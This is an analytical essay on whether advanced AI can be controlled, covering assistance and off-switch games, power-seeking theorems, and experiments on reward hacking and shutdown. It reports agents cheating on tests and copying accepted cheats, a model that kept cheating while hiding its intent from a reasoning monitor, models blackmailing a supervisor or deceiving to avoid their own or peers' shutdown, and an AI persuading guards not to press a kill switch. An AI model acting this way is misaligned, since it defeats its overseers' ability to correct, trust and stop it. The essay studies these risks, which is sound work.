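The off-switch game is a small case of Russell's general remedy, the assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a set of parameters, *θ*, that describe what the person wants. Only the person knows *θ* at the start, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does, says and corrects. The machine does best by acting on what it has learned while continuing to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds shutdown to the assistance game by attaching a shutdown instruction to each act.

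When developers train a chatbot on human ratings, an answer that fools the raters gets the same reward as one that deserves its rating. In an assistance game, the reward depends on *θ* itself, so the machine gains nothing by fooling the person. The machine also has a reason to ask questions, which training on single highly rated answers tends to discourage. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-authored, makes this case for assistance games.

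Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy worlds with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a bigger one in a version of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan which the assistant can't see. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task. Early in training it mostly learned that placing blocks tends to be wrong, and it settled on building almost nothing. The researchers' own algorithm uses one part to predict the person's goal and next moves, and another to plan with those predictions.

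They tested it first with a simulated builder. Working alone, the builder completed 71% of the house on average and needed 200 block placements and removals. With the new assistant, the pair completed 80% and the builder needed 158. Real players also needed fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant made a wall too tall and a player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

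This is good evidence that assistance games can work at some scale, but weaker evidence about control, because the experiment measured helpfulness and not whether the assistant would accept shutdown. Minecraft also made it easy to specify what the person wanted, which is the hardest part. No dataset covers everything that people value, but the researchers had a dataset of house plans, so the training software had access to *θ* and could compute the correct reward for every block.

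There is also a limit to what a machine can infer from behaviour. If *θ* could describe either of two goals, the person's first move might suit both. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant that interprets people as if they were acting alone can then be unable to become certain of the goal. For example, suppose one move is the single best first move for the first goal, but ties with another move as the best for the second. An assistant that starts with even odds and sees that move can become only two-thirds confident of the first goal, even if the person never makes a mistake. A person who knows that the assistant is watching can do better by choosing moves that are easier to interpret. Assistance games are generally intractable to solve exactly, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a version in which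 the person and the assistant interact repeatedly.

### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty is the right kind. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it isn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the machine calculates 2 + 52*θ* instead. It expects either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it.

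The faulty machine causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The most anyone can gain in the remaining games is 2, so the average is negative however well the person gives orders. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The faulty machine is still uncertain about *θ*, but no possible value of *θ* would make shutting down look better, so it has no reason to obey the button.

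Carey then hard-coded the machine to obey the button, which raised the average to 0.9. That worked until the machine had a way to avoid situations in which the button was available. Rewarding it for shutting down didn't work either. A large reward made it shut down even when nothing was wrong with it, and when the reward equaled the expected reward for continuing, the machine would avoid the button for a trivial benefit.

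Carey concludes that shutdown should not depend on getting everything else right, because an off switch exists to deal with mistakes. He recommends a small, simple module whose code engineers can verify, which can override the rest of the machine, and which the machine has a slight incentive to keep. He thinks such a design is feasible within Russell's framework, so the paper is a criticism of relying on uncertainty alone, and much less of assistance games in general.

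Neth's objections are more philosophical. One is that a machine might not value learning. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. A machine that suspects it will process the information badly can also rationally refuse it, and any real machine has grounds for that suspicion, because exact probabilistic updating is computationally intractable in general. This breaks the guarantee, but it doesn't show that machines would often refuse to learn what people want.

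The objection about misleading answers is more troubling. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, must decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. That advantage disappears if Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, which could happen if she mishears the question, is unsure what she wants, or says yes to be polite. Above that error rate, Rob might still listen to her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

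One reply is that Rob would be right to ignore Alice. If it really does know better, she is better off on average, just as the toddler is. Neth answers that this is acceptable only if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down a correct objective, but now they have to write down correct initial beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard. A second reply is that such cases might be rare. Neth sees no good reason to think so, and even a single case could be irreversible. He borrows another example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

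Neth seems right that the difficulty has moved rather than disappeared, but moving it may still be worthwhile. A fixed objective that leaves out the colour of the sky gives it no weight, whereas a machine with broad beliefs might assign a small probability to people caring about it a great deal. Because so much would be at stake if they did, the machine would then have reason to ask. Broad beliefs can be useful without being correct in detail, as long as they include the thing that matters, but a sign error like Carey's would stop them from helping.

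### When the machine knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption, again with Russell as a co-author. In their example, an assistant has some code that would delete files on a person's computer. Only the person knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

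| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse when she has version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree when she has version 2.0. The average value over all four cases is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So even an assistant that shares the person's interests exactly, and serves a perfectly rational person, should sometimes act without asking her.

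The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her which code it has. She could then run only compatible code, for an average of 2, and the assistant could defer every time. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. That may be impossible with very capable machines, because a person would not have time to absorb all of a machine's observations. Giving the person only some of the missing information can also make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, this happened when she could see her full version number instead of just the first digit, even though the average rose from 1 to 4/3.

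The paper's best argument against a machine bypassing the person, even when she gets more of what she wants, is that the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. If it doesn't, a machine that bypasses her to increase that payoff recreates the Midas problem.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) rewards deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. His design has five rewards, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He weights them so that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that an assistant with these rewards always waits for the person in a one-round version of the game, even when it has private information. He also proves that no single reward of the ordinary kind can meet all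 the usual requirements for accepting correction across a class of environments where the machine could tamper with its own reward.

This answers Garber and colleagues within their own setting, but makes the assistant somewhat less useful when it cannot explain what it knows. It also needs all five rewards to be right. Developers would have to train a system to recognise deference, truthfulness and so on, and if it learns them with some error, the proof only bounds the probability of failure. Nayebi acknowledges that this leaves the ordinary problem of getting good enough training data. Specifying five things is still much easier than specifying everything people value, and this approach is probably the most promising reply to the premise.

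### Whether language models fit the standard model

These results all concern machines that calculate which action has the highest expected value. Neth notes that nothing in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to this calculation. Nobody writes an objective into the finished model, either.

The standard model describes how language models are trained. Pre-training minimises a fixed penalty for poor predictions, and reinforcement learning maximises a fixed reward. But training selects weights that score well, and the resulting model need not pursue the score. A model that learned to write polite answers because raters liked them may keep writing them when no rater will see them. Russell considers language models a worse case than Midas because Midas knew what he had asked for, whereas developers do not know what goals a model has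 learned.

Incomplete instructions matter less, though, when the system can infer what they leave out. A model asked to plan a cheap holiday will usually assume that the travellers want to eat. The outcome then depends more on whether training has made the model act on what it knows, as in Hinton's carbon dioxide example.

Russell's remedy also loses some of its force, because the off-switch theorem offers no guarantee for a system that doesn't weigh its options in the way the theorem requires. Developers can still build something similar around a language model. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) represents the user's intention as text that the agent is uncertain about. The agent's score is how well it serves that intention minus a penalty for what it and the user do, so it has a reason to ask a question only when the answer is likely to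 raise the score by more than the exchange lowers it. The agent's model of the user is deliberately imperfect, which is realistic, but Carey and Neth warn about imperfect models of people.

### Reward hacking

Researchers can study this in the laboratory through reward hacking, by setting up a task where the measure of success conflicts with what they have plainly asked for. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with a total of 20,111 agents, where an agent in a multi-round experiment is counted once per round.

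The agents had to solve programming problems. Each problem came with tests that the agent could run, and one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by adding a line that returned the wrong answer for that input. The instructions forbade this and told agents that could not complete the task as specified to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could abort or submit a correct program that failed.

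Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record of past work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given this sentence. Team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

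When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% of agents that saw this also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked well when nobody had yet accepted the cheat, and only 20% of agents then cheated. Once the system had accepted it, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

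The habit carried over to new problems within one conversation. On a second problem where the record was empty, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem in those networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

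These results don't fit the standard model neatly. A machine that simply maximised its test score would have cheated when working alone, but 93% of lone agents didn't. The agents' goals seem to have depended on context, including cues about what the system would accept. Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why one sentence had such a large effect. Agents may also learn from the record a method that works, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

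This is mixed evidence for Russell's premise. The experimenters stated the rule in plain words, and many agents broke it anyway. So the failure lay less in specifying the objective than in getting the agents to follow it. In one way that is a worse problem, because longer and better instructions won't necessarily fix it.

The behavior is also clearly not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is roughly what a machine in the off-switch game does when it defers to a human, though nobody had solved an assistance game to produce it. It is uncertain whether the model's developer deserves much credit, since Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

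The study has other limits. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test built in, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Language models judged which submissions counted as cheating, though they were not shown which experimental condition each came from. The experiments show agents doing the wrong thing, but not people losing control of them, because the cheating did no harm and nobody tried and failed to stop an agent.

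Developers can train a model not to cheat, but they need a way to detect cheating, and that gives the model another measure to satisfy. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect a model's cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's judgement part of the reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to.

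## Why a system might seek control or resist shutdown

The argument's second premise is that sufficiently capable systems gain reasons to resist correction. Those reasons can come from ordinary planning, without fear, pride or a wish to live.

### Instrumental subgoals

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent seeks because it helps to reach another goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a few of these help with nearly any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine with the goal of calculating digits of π and one with the goal of making paperclips will both get further if they keep running and have more computers. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this idea, known as the thesis of instrumental convergence, in 2008, but Bostrom's version is the best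 known.

Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. If both are true, intelligence alone won't make a machine benevolent, and people can predict some of what it will seek without knowing its final goal.

Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Nobody has given it the goal of surviving, but it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, as Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). If the robot plans well and fetching coffee is its only goal, it has a reason to keep people away from its off switch. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this reasoning only because it is unsure what people want.

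Retraining can be as bad for a machine's current goals as shutdown. If a machine's goal is to make paperclips and its owners retrain it to minimise the number of paperclips, there will probably be fewer of them, so the machine has a reason to prevent the retraining. A system that tries to preserve both itself and its goals could therefore be hard to stop or correct.

Hinton's carbon dioxide example is different because getting rid of people is a direct way to cut emissions, not a subgoal that would serve almost any goal. Ma reports that Hinton conceded a "really smart" AI would realise nobody wanted that. His concession weakens the worry about misunderstood instructions, but not the worry about the coffee robot, which can understand exactly why its owner wants coffee and still be unable to deliver it after a shutdown.

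Some goals give a system very little reason to seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing technology would delay the delivery. The machine has a reason to avoid shutdown, but only until it delivers the milk.

Gallow also separates two claims that Bostrom conflated: that something would be useful to have, and that an agent will pursue it. A billion dollars would be useful to most people, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Someone who would like the money from robbing a bank may still care more about other people, fairness and the law. The subgoal argument therefore identifies an incentive, but whether a system acts on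 it depends on the drawbacks of acting and on what else the system values.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the informal argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by asking which actions are best under most of the reward functions a machine might have.

Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose any of three others. Each of the four outcomes gets a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. The highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the four, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, it would be best 99 times in 100.

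Turner and colleagues' argument does not require the rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to shutdown and three other outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these arrangements, and one of the other outcomes gets it in 18. Rearranging the rewards in a function that favours shutdown therefore produces more functions that favour staying on than functions that favour shutdown.

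One definition of a position's power is, roughly, the average of the best result a machine could get from there, across the rewards it might have. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, a position with one available outcome has a power of 1/2, one with two has 2/3, and one with three has 3/4. Power in this sense only means having useful options, and a machine that has been shut down has none.

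The video game Pac-Man is a concrete example of why a system might resist shutdown. The player dies on touching a ghost, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

The shutdown result applies to machines that optimise their average reward over the long run. A machine that optimises only its next reward gains nothing from having more options later. The theorems also assume a finite world that the machine can fully observe. They assume optimal behaviour too, which trained systems rarely achieve in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal machines would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they didn't prove it.

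The toy case's figure of three in four assumes that the machine loses nothing by resisting shutdown. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and staying on lowers the machine's reward by *c*, the chance that staying on is best falls from 3/4 to 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4. A reduction of 0.25 brings the chance down to about 50%, and a reduction of 0.5 brings it to about 27%.

Resisting shutdown might have smaller drawbacks for a more capable machine, which would strengthen the premise for such systems. Gallow warns against assuming this, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, and the orthogonality thesis is supposed to leave open what a capable agent wants. That objection is fair for drawbacks such as having to deceive people, which an agent may not dislike. But the risk of failure counts against most plans whatever their goal, and greater skill reduces that risk.

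### Whether trained systems resemble random draws

The main objection to the theorems is that developers put a great deal of effort into training an AI to behave well, rather than choosing its objective at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't also reward harmful power-seeking.

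Thorstad argues that counting reward functions is a poor guide anyway. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the machine can move among but never leave. In each state, it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland adds ten outcomes in place of the one, staying on in the toy case is best only 3 times in 13. If real machines would fall for this, designers have an easy fix for shutdown resistance. If a sensible machine would regard all ten outcomes as much the same, the number of outcomes tells us little about what it will do. This seems to me<br>

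 a strong objection to any exact figure such as three in four, which depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. It does less damage to the simpler point that shutdown usually ends a machine's chances of reaching its goal.

Krakovna and Kramar tried in 2023 to bring training into the theory. As Thorstad explains, they considered only reward functions that lead to the best behaviour in situations from training, and treated all of these as equally likely. Under these assumptions, training does not constrain what the functions reward in new situations. If a new situation offers shutdown alongside many other options, most of the remaining reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

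Thorstad objects that learning doesn't work like this. Somebody who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake just because the situation is new. Language models also learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. This convincingly describes typical behaviour, but in Vaid's cheating experiments, one sentence about what the system accepted greatly changed how often agents cheated. This suggests that what a model has learned can depend on cues its developers didn't have in mind.

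Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent machine's desires are drawn at random. On that assumption, in a single choice between two acts, the machine is as likely to prefer one as the other. Gallow finds only three general tendencies: to leave less to chance, to keep more choices for later and, in many decisions, to preserve its present desires.

Keeping choices open can mean risking survival. Suppose a machine can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Because playing leads to more possible choices, a machine with random desires is more likely to play. Gallow also stresses that a choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom pick either.

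The finding about preserving desires matters most for control, since Gallow accepts that a machine inclined to preserve its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change them. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this finding in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

One weakness in Gallow's analysis is the assumption that a machine's desire for one outcome is unrelated to its desire for another. A machine that likes one world full of paperclips will probably like a similar one. Gallow has replied by asking critics which probability distribution they would use instead. The question is hard for both sides, because a claim about "most goals" has no clear meaning without some way of weighting those goals.

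*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assuming a distribution over goals by arguing that people's power to override an agent is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal. The argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and the paper concedes that this doesn't amount to a prediction.

Tarsney partly defends Bostrom. He models a more powerful position as one from which an agent can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that, in some cases, agents with random goals tend to prefer it. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked this way. An agent that likes most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants a better chance of the few good ones.

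The ranking becomes clear when an agent can get nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost anything it wanted. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument predicts much more about systems with a good chance of such power than about systems in a world where many strong actors check one another. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough reason to worry. That is a reasonable reply to critics who show only that resistance is uncertain, since the dispute is about whether control can be assured.

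An agent may also have many goals that restrain one another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the usual scenarios for assuming that a machine has one overriding goal, when people and other evolved agents have no single measure of success. Thorstad similarly points out that a system might want both to finish its task and to respect people's wishes.

Elliott Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably prevent shutdown. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change the agent's preference in two ways. The request is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will mind ignoring it. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found but drops it when he asks. This shows that resistance isn't inevitable, but developers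 still have to establish that a particular system has preferences like the dog's.

Designers could instead try to remove the incentive to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in a grid without preferring longer or shorter games. An ordinary agent learns to prolong the game if that lets it collect more coins, but theirs chose randomly between long and short games. Thorstad points out that these agents give up coins by choosing this way, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the longer game offers enough extra coins.

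Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that machines will resist shutdown even when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. But control can also fail in much less extreme cases. He says that even opponents of the catastrophic argument are unlikely to deny that some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future systems will unless there is substantial intervention.

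### Experiments on replacement and shutdown

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) says the philosophical critiques "change the empirical burden". If theory can't settle how trained systems behave, researchers have to find out through experiments.

In the best-known experiment, Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Lynch and colleagues gave a model access to a fictional company's emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

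Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but their goals did not conflict with the company's. Telling the models not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

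These rates are weak evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The researchers invented the supervisor and the affair, and deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. A language model may also have treated the emails as the start of a thriller and continued the plot. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested, which is evidence against the idea that it was knowingly playing a part. A model's statements about its beliefs may be unreliable, though, and a model with access to real email can do harm even if it is only acting out a harmful role.

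Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, ran a simpler experiment, which Thorstad describes in detail. They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

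At that point the models had an unfinished task, and nobody had told them to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and fell to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

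Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested whether models that resisted shutdown wanted to survive or had misunderstood what people wanted most. Its researchers examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model was mistakenly trying to finish what it took to be the main task. It stopped resisting when they stated clearly that complying with shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers explained how to comply, or when they said they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system.

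The last result is especially hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive, because a model with that drive should have been more likely to resist when told it would be permanently deleted. Confusion about priorities better explains the behavior of most of the models. It is a weaker explanation for Grok 4, which often resisted even after the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over its task.

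But a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task behaves much like Russell's coffee robot, and the subgoal argument doesn't require a separate wish to live. The follow-up shows that clear instructions could override this subgoal in the models tested, which is encouraging. It doesn't show what would happen if the conflicting goal came from training rather than another instruction. Operators in an emergency may also word their instructions less carefully than researchers who have had time to revise theirs.

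Thorstad adds that nothing of value was at stake in the shutdown test, that it was one study of one kind of task, and that the stubborn resistance came mainly from one model. These points limit how far the results should be generalised. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the percentages could be well above or below the rates for current systems.

### Self-preservation learned from people

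Russell's other explanation is that models pick up a survival instinct from the people whose writing they learn from. Hinton made a similar claim about manipulation in 2023. Hogg reported him saying that AI systems would be persuasive because they would have learned from every novel and from "all the books by Machiavelli".

Some early evidence fits this explanation. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that models with more training on human ratings more often expressed a wish to avoid shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that choosing to keep running in an artificial scenario doesn't show that a model has a self-preservation motive. A model trained on human writing could give such answers without ever acting on them.

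The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) describes a 2026 study of "peer preservation," in which AI models act to protect other models. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems, although nobody had told them to.

The coffee robot's reasoning doesn't easily explain this, since a model can usually finish its own task whether or not another model survives. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may have learned from human examples of protecting loved ones and strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If either suggestion is right, a model could resist a shutdown order because of a trait that people would normally consider good.

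## Whether people can control something more intelligent than themselves

The argument's third premise is that people cannot rely on outthinking systems more intelligent than they are. How much a system's resistance matters depends on whether this is true. Russell and Hinton both support the premise with comparisons to animals and families, and Hinton adds a technical reason to expect the gap in intelligence to become large.

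### The gorilla problem

Russell calls his version the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas' future now depends on what people allow. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes his definition of the problem in *Human Compatible* as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

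Russell (2022) made the same argument in three steps in *If We Succeed*: intelligence gives people power over other species, people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and people will therefore have to keep power over those systems forever. He called this "a good trick if you can do it" on a World Economic Forum podcast, and he put the problem to the Senate in 2023.

The comparison with gorillas is weak in one respect. People design AI systems, choose what they learn and control the resources they run on, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans. Russell would agree, since his assistance game is an attempt to use that advantage while people still have it.

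Intelligence gave people power over gorillas only indirectly. An unarmed person alone in a forest is no match for a gorilla. As Transpolitica points out, people control stronger animals through technology and numbers as well as cunning, and those took thousands of generations to build up. An AI system might not need so long, because the computers, bank accounts and people for hire it could use already exist.

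Hinton told Zhao that a kill switch won't work against a much more intelligent AI, even one that can only talk, because the AI would persuade whoever guards the switch not to press it. It would explain that pressing the switch would cut off the electricity and starve the world. At a conference in August 2025, Hinton compared people's position to that of a three-year-old whom an adult bribes with candy, as Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*.

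His kill-switch example mixes two problems. If shutting down the AI really would cut off the electricity, the guard has not been fooled, and the mistake was to let the power grid depend on the AI. Keeping a backup would solve that. If the AI is lying, the operators could require several people to agree, or forbid the guard to talk to it. These precautions are worth taking, but somebody still has to read the AI's work for it to be useful, and anything they read could be an attempt to persuade them.

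### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton expects a large gap partly because digital systems can share knowledge in a way that people cannot. Two copies of a neural network start with identical weights, and each copy's weights change as it learns from different material. The operators then average the two sets of weights and load the result into both copies.

Identical copies of a neural network can train on different texts and then share what they learned by averaging their weights. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.56 in a copy trained on medical papers and to 0.48 in a copy trained on court judgments. Both copies then get the average, 0.52, so each has learned from text it was never trained on. With the simplest training algorithm and equal amounts of text, averaging the copies after one step each gives exactly the same weights as one step on both texts together.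 With more copies, a single network can learn from far more experience than anybody could have in a lifetime. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so a doctor has to teach a student slowly, through words and examples.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, thinks Hinton's argument about superintelligence is science fiction. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), published in the newspaper *Libération* on October 4, he said that "none of the steps in this argument is credible." As Jordan summarised it, Hinton believes that researchers have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, that they can make as many copies as they like, and that combining what the copies learn would lead to exponential growth and so to superintelligence.

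Hinton told Zhao that understanding how the brain learns had been his mission in life and that he "sort of failed at that", although he does think that language models understand sentences in much the same way as people do. The copying argument depends only on what artificial networks can do, so it doesn't require understanding how the brain works.

A trained model is a file of numbers, so copying it is routine. Developers also routinely pool what copies learn during training. They spread the work across thousands of chips, each of which processes different examples, and combine the resulting adjustments so that every chip continues with the same weights. Pooling is harder if copies learn separately for a long time, because the same weight can end up serving different functions in each copy, and a model made by averaging their weights may then work worse than any of them.

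Jordan's argument about exponential growth is stronger. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel on a research problem and let them share findings and code as text, without changing their weights. When the copies chose their own approaches, they soon converged on a few ideas, such as having a model train on its own answers. They made faster progress when the researchers gave each one a different direction. Identical copies tend to repeat one another's work, so a thousand of them may accomplish much less than a thousand different researchers.

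Hinton also expects a large gap because a model can learn without new data, by finding and resolving contradictions among the beliefs it already has. According to Lichtenberg, he compares this to AlphaGo, which became far better than humans at the board game Go once it generated its own training games instead of imitating experts. This kind of learning seems most plausible in mathematics, where a computer can check the conclusions. In other fields, a model may resolve a contradiction by keeping the wrong belief.

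The premise doesn't require exponential growth, which neither mechanism shows will happen. The gap in the relevant skills only has to become wide enough that people no longer notice what a system is doing.

### Babies, boards, voters and animals

Hinton told Zhao that the only example he knows of a much less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Yet the baby has very little control in the ordinary sense. Its crying gets it fed, but it can't stop her from having it vaccinated, and it gets what it needs only because she cares about it. The example is therefore poor evidence that a weak party can be in charge.

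Company boards are a better example of control. The directors of a drug company may understand little of what its chemists do, but they can still cancel a project or dismiss the head of research. They can hire other chemists to check the work, and courts will enforce their decisions. The chemists' advantage is also limited to chemistry. They are no better than the directors at law or accounting, and probably no better at telling when someone is lying.

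Voters remove finance ministers who understand the budget far better than they do. Voters don't have to study the budget themselves, because opposition politicians and journalists do, and some of them want to expose the minister's mistakes. This fails when officials gain control of the army, the courts or the counting of votes. Expertise alone doesn't let a minister ignore an election, but it can help someone take over those institutions.

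People's control of animals is the reverse case, because people are the more intelligent party. A horse is much stronger than its rider but still goes where the rider wants, so strength doesn't determine who is in control. Intelligence doesn't always determine it either. People have tried for centuries to get rid of rats, and cities are still full of them, although rats don't decide how people run the cities.

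So the premise is false if it means that people can never control anyone who knows more than they do. They often do, as long as the gap is modest or narrow and others as capable as the expert can check the work. Hinton's claim is about a much larger gap, and nothing here contradicts it. But there have been hardly any chances to observe a counterexample, because humans are the only species so far ahead of the rest, and no weaker party has ever designed the stronger one. The lack of a precedent is a good reason for caution but weak evidence that control is impossible.

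### Intelligence, power and the wish to dominate

Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. A brilliant prisoner may therefore have far less power than a mediocre dictator. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think control is tractable, emphasize this difference between intelligence and power. An AI system has no bank account or email access until someone provides them or it obtains them through persuasion or hacking.

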